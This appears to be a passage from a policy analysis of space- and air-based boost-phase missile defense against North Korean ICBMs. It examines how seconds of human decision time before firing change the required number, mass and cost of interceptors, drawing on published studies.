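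By then the first stage of a solid-fuel missile has also burned out. The satellite detects the bright first-stage plume stopping and a weaker one beginning, which strongly suggests solid fuel. A liquid-fuel missile would still be on its first stage, which the liquid-fuel model in the 2003 study doesn't drop until 120 seconds after launch. Once the defense knows the type of fuel, it can estimate how long the engines will burn and how fast the missile will gain speed, and so predict the intercept point much more accurately.

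A shorter wait might be enough to learn this. The two solid-fuel missiles modeled in 2003 drop their first stages 60 to 65 seconds after launch, which is 15 to 20 seconds after the first firing solution. A 20-second wait would usually include the change of stages for such missiles, though the defense would have less time to measure the second stage's acceleration. The published studies compare waits of zero and 30 seconds, with little analysis of times in between.

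Waiting longer than 30 seconds creates another problem because the missile's plume dims sharply at altitudes of 50 to 70 km, where the air becomes too thin to keep the exhaust gases burning. The solid-fuel models pass through this region between about 80 and 95 seconds. The older DSP satellites might lose sight of the missile there, in the same period when an interceptor fired at 75 seconds would need its first course corrections.

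The extra time is less informative for the liquid-fuel missile. Thirty seconds after its firing solution, at 95 seconds, the missile is still burning its first stage. The defense has a longer track and can conclude that the missile probably isn't an ordinary solid-fuel ICBM, but it has not yet seen a change of stages. However, the defense can keep watching for longer. After 60 seconds of decision time, an interceptor would still have 160 seconds to reach the missile, more than it would have against the solid-fuel missile with no decision time.

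A longer track can show that a rocket is heading away from the United States, or that it is behaving like a known ICBM, but it may not show what the rocket is carrying or why someone launched it. Some harmless launches look very much like attacks at this stage.

### How long people need to assess a warning

Barton and colleagues chose the 30-second figure to test the effect of a delay, not from measurements of how fast officers work. They gave the burnout of the first stage as an example of what the defense could learn in that time. They expected that the defense would usually want some extra time to assess the situation before firing. The figure doesn't establish whether a person could understand the new data and act on it within the same 30 seconds.

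The National Research Council estimated that the existing defense, which intercepts warheads in midcourse, would take about a minute to detect and identify a threatening launch. That is close to the 45 to 65 seconds that the American Physical Society allows for detection and tracking, although the council's estimate may include some human checking. By the council's estimate, the defense then has a few minutes to ask for permission to fire, get a decision and pass it to the crew. The council called even this schedule challenging.

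Those few minutes, the closest published comparison, are several times longer than the 30 seconds of decision time in boost-phase studies. If the authorities took two minutes after the first firing solution to authorize an interceptor against a Hwasong-18, the missile would have reached its last useful intercept point. If they took three minutes to authorize one against a Hwasong-15, the interceptor would have 40 seconds left to reach the missile.

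People tend to use the time they have, though, and a well-trained crew with a narrow set of questions could probably work much faster than a process that ends with the president. The crew might only have to confirm that two independent satellites saw the launch and that the track came from a known missile base. Thirty seconds seems possible for that check if the crew is already alert and looking at the right screen, but much less plausible for a conversation with someone who has to be found and briefed first. In its account of the 2003 study, the Arms Control Association likewise concluded that field commanders would have little or no time to consult their superiors before firing.

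### Whether better sensors and machine learning could win time back

Better satellites have already shortened the timetable, at least in theory. Barton and colleagues compared the DSP satellites with a generic modern system, which they designed because the performance of the planned replacement was secret. DSP scans the Earth every ten seconds, while the modern design covers the visible face of the Earth in less than a second and locates a rocket to within about 300 meters.

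| | DSP satellites | Modern design |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a solid-fuel missile | 35 s | 30 s |
| Firing solution, solid fuel | 65 s | 45 s |
| Detects a liquid-fuel missile | 50 s | 45 s |
| Firing solution, liquid fuel | 80 s | 65 s |

The gain is 20 seconds for a solid-fuel missile and 15 for a liquid-fuel one. Only five seconds of it comes from earlier detection, and the rest from faster tracking. The American Physical Society's time budget already includes these savings, so they can't be counted again. But the modern design uses technology from the early 2000s, so current equipment might do better.

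The American Physical Society writes that machine learning, together with better or more widely distributed sensors, might bring "as-yet-unquantified improvements" in estimating the missile's path and deciding whether to fire. Booz Allen Hamilton was more confident when it presented its Brilliant Swarms interceptors. According to Wright, its presenters appeared to argue that "advanced tracking" with artificial intelligence would let the system fire very early.

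The case for faster tracking is fairly strong. Much of the 15 seconds goes to overcoming measurement errors. If two position fixes are each off by 300 meters in opposite directions, they have to be about 5 km apart before the heading is good to 7 degrees, and the missile needs several seconds to cover that distance. A closer sensor would be more precise. The modern design sits about 36,000 km up, where each pixel covers about a kilometer of ground. If the same telescope were 1,000 km away, each pixel would cover about 30 meters. Watching the whole Earth from low orbit takes many satellites, but an interceptor constellation would have many anyway, and Booz Allen intends each of its satellites to serve as a sensor too.

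A machine-learning program might pick out a plume against bright ground, which would make it practical to use the wavelengths that reach the surface. It might also recognize a type of missile from its plume's brightness and its early acceleration, without waiting for the first stage to burn out. To do that well, it would need recordings of similar missiles. Barton and colleagues knew of no collection of plume measurements for the countries that worried them, and warned against extrapolating from American rockets. US satellites have presumably recorded North Korea's ICBM tests since then, but there have not been many tests, and an attacker could change the plume or the flight path.

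No software can detect a missile through thick cloud, however. On a clear day, better sensors might detect one almost at ignition and save up to 30 seconds. On a cloudy day, they still could not detect it until it climbed out of the cloud, so only the 15 seconds of tracking could shrink, perhaps by 5 to 10 seconds. This is a rough estimate, and a careful one would need data that governments keep secret.

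Wright doubts that very early firing would be worthwhile, even if faster tracking made it possible, because the defense would still be uncertain about where the missile was going. Better measurements of the missile's position and motion reduce part of this uncertainty, but they can't show a turn that it has yet to make. A program that uses the usual flight path of a Hwasong-18 can predict the turn, but the prediction fails if the attacker has chosen a different path.

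The disagreement is hard to settle because the public numbers come from so few independent sources. Wright's 2026 paper and the American Physical Society's 2025 report both take their tracking times largely from the 2003 study. The National Research Council used similar values. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that anyone has recently tested the 45-second figure against new satellites. Booz Allen has not published its own tracking time.

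Wright objects to firing early, but the defense could still use the saved seconds for a decision. If better tracking produced a firing solution at 35 seconds and the defense still fired at 45, an officer would gain ten seconds to decide without reducing the interceptor's time to reach the missile. The officer would be judging a missile that had barely cleared the clouds, with its first stage still burning.

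## Airborne lasers, drones and ships as alternatives to orbit

A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly, so a defense that used one could spend on the decision much of the time an interceptor would need for flight. The Pentagon pursued this idea from 1996 to 2012 with the Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 carrying a chemical laser. Other designers kept the interceptor rocket but tried to bring it closer to the launch site on trucks, ships, drones or fighters. The main argument for orbit is that these platforms had no place to wait that was both safe and close enough to the missile.

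### A laser in a 747

Engineers designed the Airborne Laser to destroy short-range missiles like those Iraq fired in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *The Airborne Laser Anti-Missile Program* describes the goal as destroying them within one to two minutes of launch, from up to several hundred kilometers away.

Two aircraft would fly figure-eights near the launch area at about 12 km altitude, watching for plumes with their own infrared sensors. When a missile appeared, a low-power laser would light up its nose to fix its position. A second laser would put a spot on its body, and the reflection would show how the air in between was distorting the light. A flexible mirror would then reshape the main beam to cancel the distortion. The beam would only have to heat the metal until internal pressure or the strain of acceleration tore the missile apart, without needing to burn a hole in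 it.

The laser must heat the missile for a period engineers call dwell time. The American Physical Society puts this at 5 to 20 seconds for a well-focused three-megawatt laser aimed at an ICBM above 60 km. In theory, such a laser could disable a liquid-fuel missile from 600 km away and a solid-fuel missile, which resists heat better, from 300 km.

A laser that met those figures would have made the decision much easier. The defense has a firing solution about 45 seconds after launch, but a solid-fuel missile does not pass 60 km until roughly 90 seconds, so an officer could deliberate for about 45 seconds without delaying the shot. If the laser must heat the missile for 20 seconds and finish by 145 seconds, the crew could wait until 125 seconds and still stop a single missile, which allows 80 seconds for the decision. A salvo would use up that margin, because each aircraft can heat only one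 missile at a time and could stop only two between 90 and 145 seconds.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates concluded in 2009 that the Airborne Laser aircraft could not get close enough to its targets. "That 747 would have to orbit inside Iran," he told reporters, and he didn't expect Iran to allow it (U.S. Department of Defense, *Press Conference with Secretary Gates From Ft. Greely, Alaska*, 2009). Against North Korea, he said, it would have had to orbit inside North Korea and China (Satellite Today, *Gates Open To Buying 44 GMD Interceptors*, 2009). He said in a speech that the laser still couldn't kill a missile more than 50 miles (80 km) from its launch pad (Ploughshares Fund, *Gates Grounds the Airborne White Elephant Laser*). He wanted a laser 20 to 30 times more powerful (Los Angeles Times, *Test fails for airborne laser designed to shoot down missiles*, 2010).

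Gates's 80 km is far below the 300 to 600 km that the physicists calculated, partly because they analyzed the planned weapon and the prototype was weaker. The choice of target probably matters too, because short-range missiles burn out at low altitude and the beam has to cross thicker, more turbulent air than it would to reach an ICBM.

Even with a longer range, the aircraft would have been hard to keep in place. The National Research Council reported that the Air Force would need seven aircraft to keep two over one location around the clock. The crews would also need control of the surrounding airspace, since the laser couldn't fire backward and a 747 is an easy target for long-range air-defense missiles. Seizing that airspace in peacetime could start a war. The council expected the aircraft to take up position only after fighting had begun, too late to stop a surprise attack.

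Gates kept the one existing aircraft for research, and tests with it showed that the laser could work. On February 11, 2010, it destroyed a liquid-fuel missile within two minutes of launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Next for Airborne Laser?* Less than an hour later the crew aimed at a solid-fuel missile, but the shot ended before the missile broke up. In September they tried a target like the first one at twice the distance, but an automatic safety feature shut the laser down too early, according to *Technology Programs*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. The Missile Defense Agency's *The Airborne Laser Test Bed* (2013) reports that the laser engaged 11 missiles in all and destroyed two, both short-range.

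The Airborne Laser program ended after 16 years and $5 billion, with the aircraft in storage in Arizona (Collina and Davenport, *Airborne Laser Mothballed*). Its managers hoped to put a lighter electric laser on a drone within a few years, but that hasn't happened. The American Physical Society finds wide agreement that no laser will be able to stop an ICBM in its boost phase within the next 15 years. The Navy is now fitting some destroyers with a 60-kilowatt laser, which has about a fiftieth of the power in the society's calculation.

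### The Kinetic Energy Interceptor

The Pentagon's other boost-phase weapon of those years was the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, the mobile ground-launched rocket whose crews would have needed advance permission to fire. Transport planes would have carried ten launchers to a country near the threat, where crews would have set them up in about three hours.

By 2009 the expected development cost had nearly doubled to $8.9 billion, and the schedule had stretched from five and a half years to at least 14. Gates complained that the rocket had never flown and that nobody had started on its third stage. He ended the program after the Pentagon had spent $1.2 billion, which left the Missile Defense Agency with no active boost-phase program, according to Arms Control Today's *MDA Tests Laser Amid Budget Cutbacks*.

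A better-managed program would still have faced the problem of where to base the interceptor. The National Research Council calculated that even a 6 km/s interceptor would have to be based in China or at sea to catch a liquid-fuel missile from North Korea.

### Where an interceptor could wait

The shortest route from North Korea to the mainland United States runs north, over China and Russia. An interceptor in South Korea or over the Sea of Japan therefore starts behind the missile and has to overtake it.

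Analysts find where an interceptor could wait by drawing a circle on the map. Its center is the point on the ground below the planned intercept, and its radius is the horizontal distance the interceptor covers between firing and impact. An interceptor fired from anywhere inside the circle can arrive in time, but the defense can use only the part that lies outside hostile territory and beyond the range of North Korea's air defenses, which may reach 100 to 200 km out to sea.

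Wells, Priedhorsky and colleagues calculated these circles in *Drone-based, Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean ICBMs* (2024), and the American Physical Society published them in its 2025 report. The table shows results for a 5 km/s interceptor launched as soon as there is a firing solution. The ICBM launch site is near the Chinese border, which favors the attacker.

| Missile | Heading for | Safe places to wait, with no decision time |
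|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | Los Angeles | Areas over the Sea of Japan |
| Hwasong-15 | Boston | A strip off North Korea's east coast if its defenses reach 100 km, almost nothing if they reach 200 km |
| Hwasong-18 | Los Angeles | A very small area if the defenses reach 100 km, nowhere if they reach 200 km |
| Hwasong-18 | Boston | Nowhere |

Thirty seconds of decision time shorten the radius by about 120 km against the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and 135 km against the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. An interceptor flying at 5 km/s covers 150 km in that time, but the radius shrinks by less because some of that distance is upward. Each second spent deciding therefore moves the edge of the circle about 4 to 4.5 km closer to the enemy's coast.

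Against the Hwasong-18, the delay eliminates the one small remaining area. It would probably also eliminate the strip for defending Boston against a Hwasong-15. That strip is only about 100 km wide, judging by how little of it remains when the air defenses reach 200 km instead of 100.

A Hwasong-15 heading for Los Angeles is the one case with time to spare, particularly if the defense leaves Alaska unprotected and accepts a later intercept. But North Korea can avoid firing in directions that suit the defense. It might also choose its launch sites for reasons unrelated to the defense, and missiles from some of those sites would be easier to reach.

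### Ships and very large rockets

A ship can carry many interceptors, but they have to fit its launch tubes. The fastest interceptor that would fit on the Navy's Aegis ships reaches about 4.5 km/s. The American Physical Society found that such a rocket could protect the East Coast from a Hwasong-15 only if the ship were in a narrow band of sea and fired with no decision time. In 2012, the National Research Council found no position outside China or North Korea that would work. The findings probably differ partly because the council modeled a missile that burned for 250 seconds, while the Hwasong-15 burns for 289.

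Richard Garwin, a physicist who designed the first hydrogen bomb test, proposed a much bigger rocket in 1999. It would weigh about 18 tonnes, reach 8.5 km/s and wait on converted cargo ships up to 1,000 km from North Korea. Garwin complains in *Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean Hwasong-15 Launched Against the United States* (2022) that the American Physical Society never analyzed this design.

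A rough calculation suggests how much time it would buy. Garwin specified an average acceleration of 10 g. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, which would reduce all these figures, the rocket would travel this far before the 260- and 145-second deadlines:

| | No decision time | 30 s of decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | about 1,290 km | about 1,030 km |
| Hwasong-18 | about 480 km | about 240 km |

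The large interceptor could wait for a human decision and still be launched from far away against a liquid-fuel missile, but against a solid-fuel missile it spends most of its flight accelerating, and a 30-second delay halves its reach.

### The drone patrol

In *Airborne Patrol to Destroy DPRK ICBMs in Powered Flight* (2017), Garwin and Theodore Postol of MIT proposed a smaller and cheaper system. Several MQ-9 Reapers, drones that the Air Force already flew, would stay over international waters near North Korea, each carrying two interceptors. Each interceptor would reach 4 km/s. It would have to be fired within 50 seconds of the missile's launch, and could then hit a liquid-fuel ICBM from 285 km away during its first stage or 390 km away early in its second. In May 2018, Garwin and Postol raised the interceptor's speed to 5 km/s and cut its weight to 490 kg in *Technical Refinements in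 Design Features of the Airborne Patrol*.

Garwin and Postol make a good case for a limited system. A rocket with a range of a few hundred kilometers can threaten missiles from a small coastal country, but not those that Russia and China keep deep inland. A constellation in orbit would also threaten Chinese missiles. The drone patrol would also be fairly cheap to run. Garwin and Postol estimated that keeping one drone on station for ten years would cost about $460 million, compared with $3.8 billion for an F-35, which can stay for only about two and a half hours per flight. They hoped the patrol would push North Korea to take negotiations seriously. The American Physical Society agrees that designers could make such a system harmless to Russian and Chinese ICBMs, but thinks both countries would need reassurance.

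The society's main technical objection is that the interceptor can't respond if the missile turns while the interceptor is coasting. The proposed booster burns for only 25 seconds, and the interceptor then coasts until the kill vehicle lights its own motor. The society prefers a 50-second burn and calculates that the shorter one adds only about 15 km of reach. The criticism is fair, but a longer burn would only shorten the coast. On a 195-second flight, with a kill vehicle whose motor burns for 35 seconds, the interceptor would coast for 135 seconds with the 25-second booster and 110 seconds with the 50-second one. A kill vehicle that could fire in short pulses from the start would help more. Garwin conceded in 2022 that the final approach needed more work, and suggested adding side thrusters and using liquid fuel for flexibility.

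He also wrote that the society's 2022 report mistakenly presented results for an interceptor flying at less than 4 km/s as results for a 5 km/s interceptor. The 2025 revision seems to address this criticism by specifying speeds that already account for gravity and air drag. It concludes that drones with 5 km/s interceptors could defend the whole continental United States against the Hwasong-15, provided that they fired immediately and North Korea's air defenses reached no farther than 100 km.

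The two sides are therefore fairly close on the liquid-fuel missile. But North Korea flew a solid-fuel ICBM, the Hwasong-18, in 2023, after Garwin had argued in October 2022 that it still hadn't tested one. He had always accepted that fast-burning missiles were a problem for his plan.

Other supporters promised more decision time than the design allows. Hudson Institute's *There's a Way to Stop a North Korean Missile Attack* claims that operators would have "nearly a minute" to judge whether a launch was genuine. On the American Physical Society's timeline, waiting 50 seconds would shorten the interceptor's reach by about 200 km, twice the width of the strip for defending Boston. By Garwin's own estimate, satellites would detect and track the missile within 20 to 40 seconds, leaving 10 to 30 seconds before the interceptor must launch.

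The 2017 briefing also lists North Korean satellite launchers among the rockets that the patrol could destroy "at will". If the policy were to shoot down every large rocket, the operator would have much less to decide, but would sometimes destroy a rocket that wasn't a weapon.

### Fighters, and the recent revival

Airborne boost-phase defense still has advocates. The Mitchell Institute (2021), a think tank on air power, proposed an inventory of 300 to 500 air-launched interceptors. The American Center for Democracy's *Application of Presently Operating Tactical Aircraft to Destroy Antiship Missile Attacks* (March 2026) argued that American and Israeli fighters in the Gulf could shoot down medium-range missiles just after launch with the AMRAAM, a standard air-to-air missile.

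Air-to-air missiles like the AMRAAM steer by pushing against the air, so they can't follow an accelerating target above about 30 km, and an ICBM does most of its burning higher than that. The American Physical Society estimates that a fighter with a newer missile of this kind would have to fly within 100 to 200 km of the launch site, which means over North Korea. Using fighters this way could make sense in a war in which the United States had already destroyed North Korea's air defenses, but it would offer little against a first strike.

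The Pentagon is funding orbital interceptors through agreements that the Space Force's Space Systems Command signed with the 12 competing companies. Waiting 30 seconds to decide also shortens an orbiting interceptor's reach, but the defense can compensate with more satellites. The American Physical Society estimates that defending against a single Hwasong-18 would take about 3,600 interceptors with that delay, instead of 1,600 without it. Adding drones over the Sea of Japan wouldn't compensate for the delay, because none of them could then reach the missile from a safe position.

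## How decision time sets the number and mass of interceptors

When a delay shortens each interceptor's reach, gaps open in the constellation's coverage. The defense can close them by putting more interceptors in orbit or by giving each one more fuel so that it flies faster. Both are expensive, and extra fuel stops helping once the delay is long enough.

### From seconds to interceptors

An interceptor keeps the orbital motion of its satellite when it fires, so engineers measure its reach from the point where the satellite would be at the moment of impact. The booster pushes the interceptor away from that moving point with a steady acceleration a until it reaches a speed V, and the interceptor then coasts. After a flight of t seconds, it has covered the distance

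d = V·t·(1 − V / (2at))

The bracket corrects for the time the interceptor takes to accelerate. The American Physical Society's standard interceptor accelerates at 10 g, ten times the acceleration of gravity, to 4 km/s. This takes about 41 seconds and leaves it about 80 km behind an interceptor that had started at full speed. For this design the formula reduces to d = 4t − 82, in kilometers, so each second of waiting reduces its reach by 4 km.

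Each interceptor guards a circle of radius d. Together the circles have to cover a band around the Earth that extends as far north and south as the satellites travel. The band's area is fixed, while the area of each circle grows with the square of its radius. The number of interceptors is therefore roughly

N ≈ k · 4R² sin L / d²

where R is the Earth's radius, L is the highest latitude covered, and k allows for overlap between circles. Halving the reach quadruples the number. For a band up to 45 degrees and a reach of 800 km, the formula gives about 180 interceptors if the circles don't overlap at all. The American Physical Society arrives at 400, because its method keeps at least one interceptor in range at every moment, which often means having more than one.

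The formulas are better for ratios than for absolute numbers. They give a reach of 800 km for a flight of 220 seconds, while the society puts it at about 1,000 km, perhaps because it also counts what the kill vehicle's own thrusters can add. But if the count for the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 with no decision time is set at 400, the formulas predict the society's other results for a single missile fairly well:

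| Missile | Decision time | Flight time | Reach | Interceptors predicted | Society's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | 0 s | 220 s | 800 km | 400 (starting point) | 400 |
| Hwasong-15 | 30 s | 190 s | 680 km | 550 | 500 |
| Hwasong-18 | 0 s | 120 s | 400 km | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Hwasong-18 | 30 s | 90 s | 280 km | 3,300 | 3,600 |

The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 leaves about half the flight time, which halves the reach and quadruples the constellation.

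### The constellation for one missile or ten

The American Physical Society gives these totals for single missiles and for salvos, which require one interceptor in range for every missile:

| Attack | No decision time | 30 s of decision time |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

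Against ten solid-fuel missiles, 30 seconds of decision time would add 20,000 interceptors. That is nearly twice the number of satellites in SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, which has about 10,500.

The same scaling gives rough figures for other delays against a single missile:

| Decision time | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 440 | 2,000 |
| 20 s | 490 | 2,500 |
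| 60 s | 820 | 10,000 |

Ten seconds of decision time, perhaps enough for an alert officer to confirm a warning, would add about 400 interceptors against one Hwasong-18 and 4,000 against ten. Doubling the constellation would allow a full minute against the liquid-fuel missile. Each additional second requires more interceptors than the last. Against a Hwasong-18, the first second adds about 2 percent to the constellation, and the thirtieth adds nearly 3 percent to a constellation that has already doubled.

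All these figures are for constellations that leave Alaska and the northern cities undefended. Protecting Alaska means hitting the Hwasong-18 missile 20 seconds earlier, which reduces an interceptor's reach as much as 20 seconds of decision time would. The constellation for one missile would grow from 1,600 interceptors to about 2,500 with automatic firing, and to about 6,500 with 30 seconds to decide, because the combined effect equals 50 seconds of decision time.

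The society also assumes that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures. If each interceptor instead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, a figure chosen only for illustration, one shot at each of ten missiles would have about an 11 percent chance of stopping all ten. Two independent shots at each would raise that chance to 66 percent but require a constellation twice as large.

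The society assumes that the interceptors are spread roughly evenly over the band of latitudes they cover, which may be too pessimistic. Satellites on tilted orbits bunch up near the northern and southern edges of that band, so if the designers put those edges just beyond the latitude where the intercepts will happen, they might need only half as many interceptors. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because missiles aimed at different American cities burn out at different latitudes and the defense can't know the target in advance.

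### Using fuel instead of numbers

The defense could also keep the number of satellites fixed and make each interceptor faster. The rocket equation gives the cost:

starting mass / final mass = e^(ΔV / Vₑ)

Here ΔV is the change in speed the rocket delivers and Vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, about 2.75 km/s for a solid-fuel booster. The mass grows exponentially because a rocket has to carry the fuel for the end of its burn through the beginning of it. Real boosters also have casings, whose weight grows with the fuel. Wright sets the casing at a tenth of the fuel's mass and uses two equal stages, which gives

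interceptor mass = kill vehicle mass / (1.1·e^(−ΔV / 2Vₑ) − 0.1)²

In his example, 2,000 satellites are in near-polar orbits at an altitude of 300 km, spaced so that each must guard a circle with a radius of 500 km. The missile burns for three minutes, and the interceptor must hit it five seconds before burnout, when the missile is about 100 km below the satellites. The interceptor therefore has to travel 510 km.

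If it fires at 45 seconds, it has 130 seconds to get there and needs a speed of 4.4 km/s. The complete satellite has a mass of 855 kg. If an officer takes 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor has 100 seconds, needs 6.6 km/s, and the satellite's mass rises to 2,490 kg. The table adds intermediate and longer delays, worked out with the same formulas:

| Decision time | Flight time | Speed needed | Satellite mass |
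|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 130 s | 4.4 km/s | 855 kg |
| 10 s | 120 s | 4.9 km/s | 1,100 kg |
| 20 s | 110 s | 5.6 km/s | 1,510 kg |
| 30 s | 100 s | 6.6 km/s | 2,490 kg |
| 40 s | 90 s | 8.2 km/s | 6,150 kg |

The first ten seconds of delay add about 250 kg to each satellite, and the ten seconds from 30 to 40 add more than 3,600 kg. After about 47 seconds, no amount of fuel would get the interceptor to its target in time. Wright's interceptor accelerates at 15 g and would need 83 seconds to cover 510 km even if it accelerated all the way. At the American Physical Society's 10 g it would need 102 seconds, so that interceptor could not make up a 30-second delay however much fuel it carried.

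Harder acceleration also shortens the booster's burn, which leaves more of the course corrections to the kill vehicle's own fuel.

The Hwasong-18 burns for about ten seconds less than the missile in Wright's example, so the satellite mass for each decision time is the one listed a row further down the table. The satellite would have a mass of about 1,100 kg with automatic firing and 6,150 kg with 30 seconds to decide.

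Adding satellites to make up for a delay requires less total mass than adding fuel. In Wright's example, the defense could make up for a 30-second delay by launching about 3,700 of the 855 kg satellites, with a total mass of 3,100 tonnes. Keeping 2,000 satellites and enlarging their boosters would take 5,000 tonnes. The society's 2003 study similarly found that an interceptor speed of about 4 km/s minimizes the total mass in orbit, because the extra fuel for faster interceptors outweighs the mass saved by needing fewer of them.

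### Why the kill vehicle can't shrink much

Most of an interceptor's mass is fuel, and the amount of fuel depends on the mass the booster has to push. Wright estimates that the kill vehicle has a mass of 30 kg without its fuel and tanks. About half of that is the thrusters and their plumbing. Sensors account for 6.6 kg, and most of the rest is electronics, batteries and structure. The fuel needed to change the kill vehicle's velocity by 2.5 km/s during the chase brings its mass to 95 kg, not including the booster and support satellite.

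Each kilogram of the empty kill vehicle adds about 28 kg to the satellite if the system fires automatically, and 83 kg if it allows 30 seconds for a decision. A kill vehicle meant only for the boost phase could omit the sensor for finding cold objects in space, which would save about 3 kg. The satellite would then be about 85 kg lighter with automatic firing, or 250 kg lighter with the 30-second decision time.

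Engineers would have to cut the empty kill vehicle from 30 kg to about 10 kg to absorb the whole 30-second delay without a heavier satellite. The four lightest suitable thrusters that Wright found for sale weigh 13 kg alone. A lighter vehicle could use smaller thrusters, so 10 kg may be possible in principle, but the vehicle would still need sensors that can find a missile's body beside its plume.

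Published estimates of the interceptor's mass, without the support satellite, differ by more than a factor of four:

| Study | Interceptor mass | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society, 2003 | 549 kg | 4 km/s, with technology expected by 2015 |
| National Research Council, 2012 | 1,800 kg | also meant for midcourse |
| American Physical Society, 2025 | about 400 kg | 4 km/s |
| Stein and colleagues, 2026 | 510 kg | 4 km/s |
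| Wright, 2026 | 610 kg | 4.4 km/s |

The society's 2025 figure is its 2003 estimate reduced by about 30 percent to account for progress in electronics and sensors. Garwin and Postol thought a 50 percent reduction was possible. The estimates by Stein and colleagues aren't independent of Wright's, since they used his equations and his kill vehicle.

A designer could also accept a small interceptor with a short range. Wright analyzes a 240 kg satellite whose interceptor reaches only 1.45 km/s. It could guard a circle 150 km in radius if it fired automatically. With 30 seconds of decision time, the radius would shrink to 100 km and the area would fall by more than half. Even with automatic firing, 2,000 of these satellites would cover only 23 percent of the sky at 45 degrees latitude. An attacker who tracked the satellites could launch through the gaps, and closing them would take about 14,000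 satellites.

### Other counts, and what they assume about time

The society's 2003 study and the National Research Council's 2012 study both considered an attack by a single missile. Stein and colleagues instead size constellations for whole groups of launchers. They vary the release time, which includes detection and tracking as well as any decision. For interceptors flying at 4 km/s, they find:

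| Threat | Released at 15 s | 30 s | 45 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean missiles, 100 s burn | 3,830 | 5,646 | 9,141 |
| 110 missiles in a Chinese silo field, 190 s burn | 22,985 | 27,319 | 33,007 |
| 34 Russian Sarmats, 345 s until the warheads are out | 2,420 | 2,646 | 2,906 |

The same 30 seconds increase the size of the constellation by a factor of 2.4 against the fast-burning North Korean missile, 1.4 against the Chinese missiles, and only 1.2 against the large Russian ones. The North Korean missile is hypothetical, and the authors chose its short burn to show this effect. The Sarmat row makes the defense look more effective than it would be, because many of the warheads would already have left the missile by the time the interceptor arrived.

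These counts are probably low because the model assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly and that their circles don't overlap. For one Hwasong-18 with no decision time, it gives about 500 interceptors, while the American Physical Society estimates 1,600. Scaling from the society's estimate instead gives well over 100,000 interceptors for the Chinese silo field. Defense One (2026) similarly writes that stopping any number of missiles from anywhere would take tens or hundreds of thousands of satellites.

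The most widely quoted count comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimated in May 2026 that handling ten missiles at once would take 7,800 interceptors. That number falls between the society's figures for automatic firing against ten liquid-fuel missiles and against ten solid-fuel ones. The office doesn't state how soon its interceptors fire. Stein and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and inferred a release time of around 15 seconds, which is before satellites could detect a missile through thick cloud.

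If they are right, the same scaling would raise the office's count from 7,800 to about 12,000 for firing at 45 seconds, and to about 19,000 for firing at 75 seconds, against missiles that burn for three minutes. But these figures rest on an inference from a simplified model, and the office may have reached 7,800 another way, such as by assuming faster interceptors.

### What the seconds cost in dollars

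The American Physical Society adds a support satellite with half the interceptor's mass, which brings each 400 kg interceptor to 600 kg in orbit. It takes its prices from the National Research Council's 2012 study, at $19 million to $32 million per tonne for hardware and $13 million to $22 million per tonne for launch. The society works out the total for a few cases, and the same masses and prices give the rest. These are the costs of the first deployment only:

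| Attack | No decision time | 30 s of decision time |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | $8–13 billion | $10–16 billion |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | $80–130 billion | $100–180 billion |
| One Hwasong-18 | $30–50 billion | $70–120 billion |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | $310–520 billion | $690–1,170 billion |

Thirty seconds of decision time cost a few billion dollars in a defense against a single liquid-fuel missile and roughly $400 billion to $650 billion in a defense against ten solid-fuel ones. The society estimates that for each ICBM an attacker adds, the defense would have to spend about 1,000 times the missile's cost to keep up.

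Replacing satellites would also add to the cost, because each lasts only about five years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* cites the budget office's calculation that keeping 7,800 interceptors in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites. The satellites would average $22 million each, and the layer would cost $743 billion including development and operations. Without this layer, the office's estimate for the whole defense falls from $1.2 trillion to $448 billion.

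Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the office had to assume the number and types of interceptors, and credited it with admitting that it doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost. The analyst Todd Harrison's projections for the whole program range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, mainly because of the orbital interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

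### Whether cheap launch and mass production can pay for time

Supporters have good reason to distrust older cost estimates, because launches have become much cheaper. In 2025, the Congressional Budget Office replaced the launch prices in earlier studies, around $10,000 per pound, with a current average of about $1,200. According to Breaking Defense (2025), this change alone cut the estimated 20-year cost by 30 to 40 percent. The estimate for the cheapest system, which Defense News (2025) describes as a constellation of 1,300 interceptors, fell from $264 billion to $161 billion.

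Further cuts in launch prices would save little. The office's 2026 estimate already assumes $500 per kilogram, a price that SpaceX's Starship might make possible, and at that price launch accounts for less than 5 percent of the interceptor layer's cost. Nearly all the rest goes to the satellites.

Designers should avoid heavy satellites when launch is expensive, but cheap launch changes the best way to add decision time. At $500 per kilogram, the extra 1,635 kg in Wright's example would cost $0.8 million per satellite to launch, or $1.6 billion for all 2,000. Making up the same 30 seconds with more satellites would take about 1,700 additional ones, at a cost of $37 billion if each costs the office's $22 million. This comparison leaves out the cost of building bigger boosters, which could be considerable, but the difference of about $35 billion would cover much of it. If Starship reaches its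 promised price, adding fuel may be the cheapest way to give an officer 30 more seconds to decide.

This would require interceptors much faster than the usual designs, with speeds of 6.6 km/s against Wright's missile and 8.2 km/s against the Hwasong-18. According to Stein and colleagues, the society considered anything much above 5 km/s highly aspirational in its 2003 study. Acceleration also limits how far this approach works. Over much of the sky, 2,000 evenly spaced satellites could engage only a single missile, so the defense would still need thousands more to deal with a salvo.

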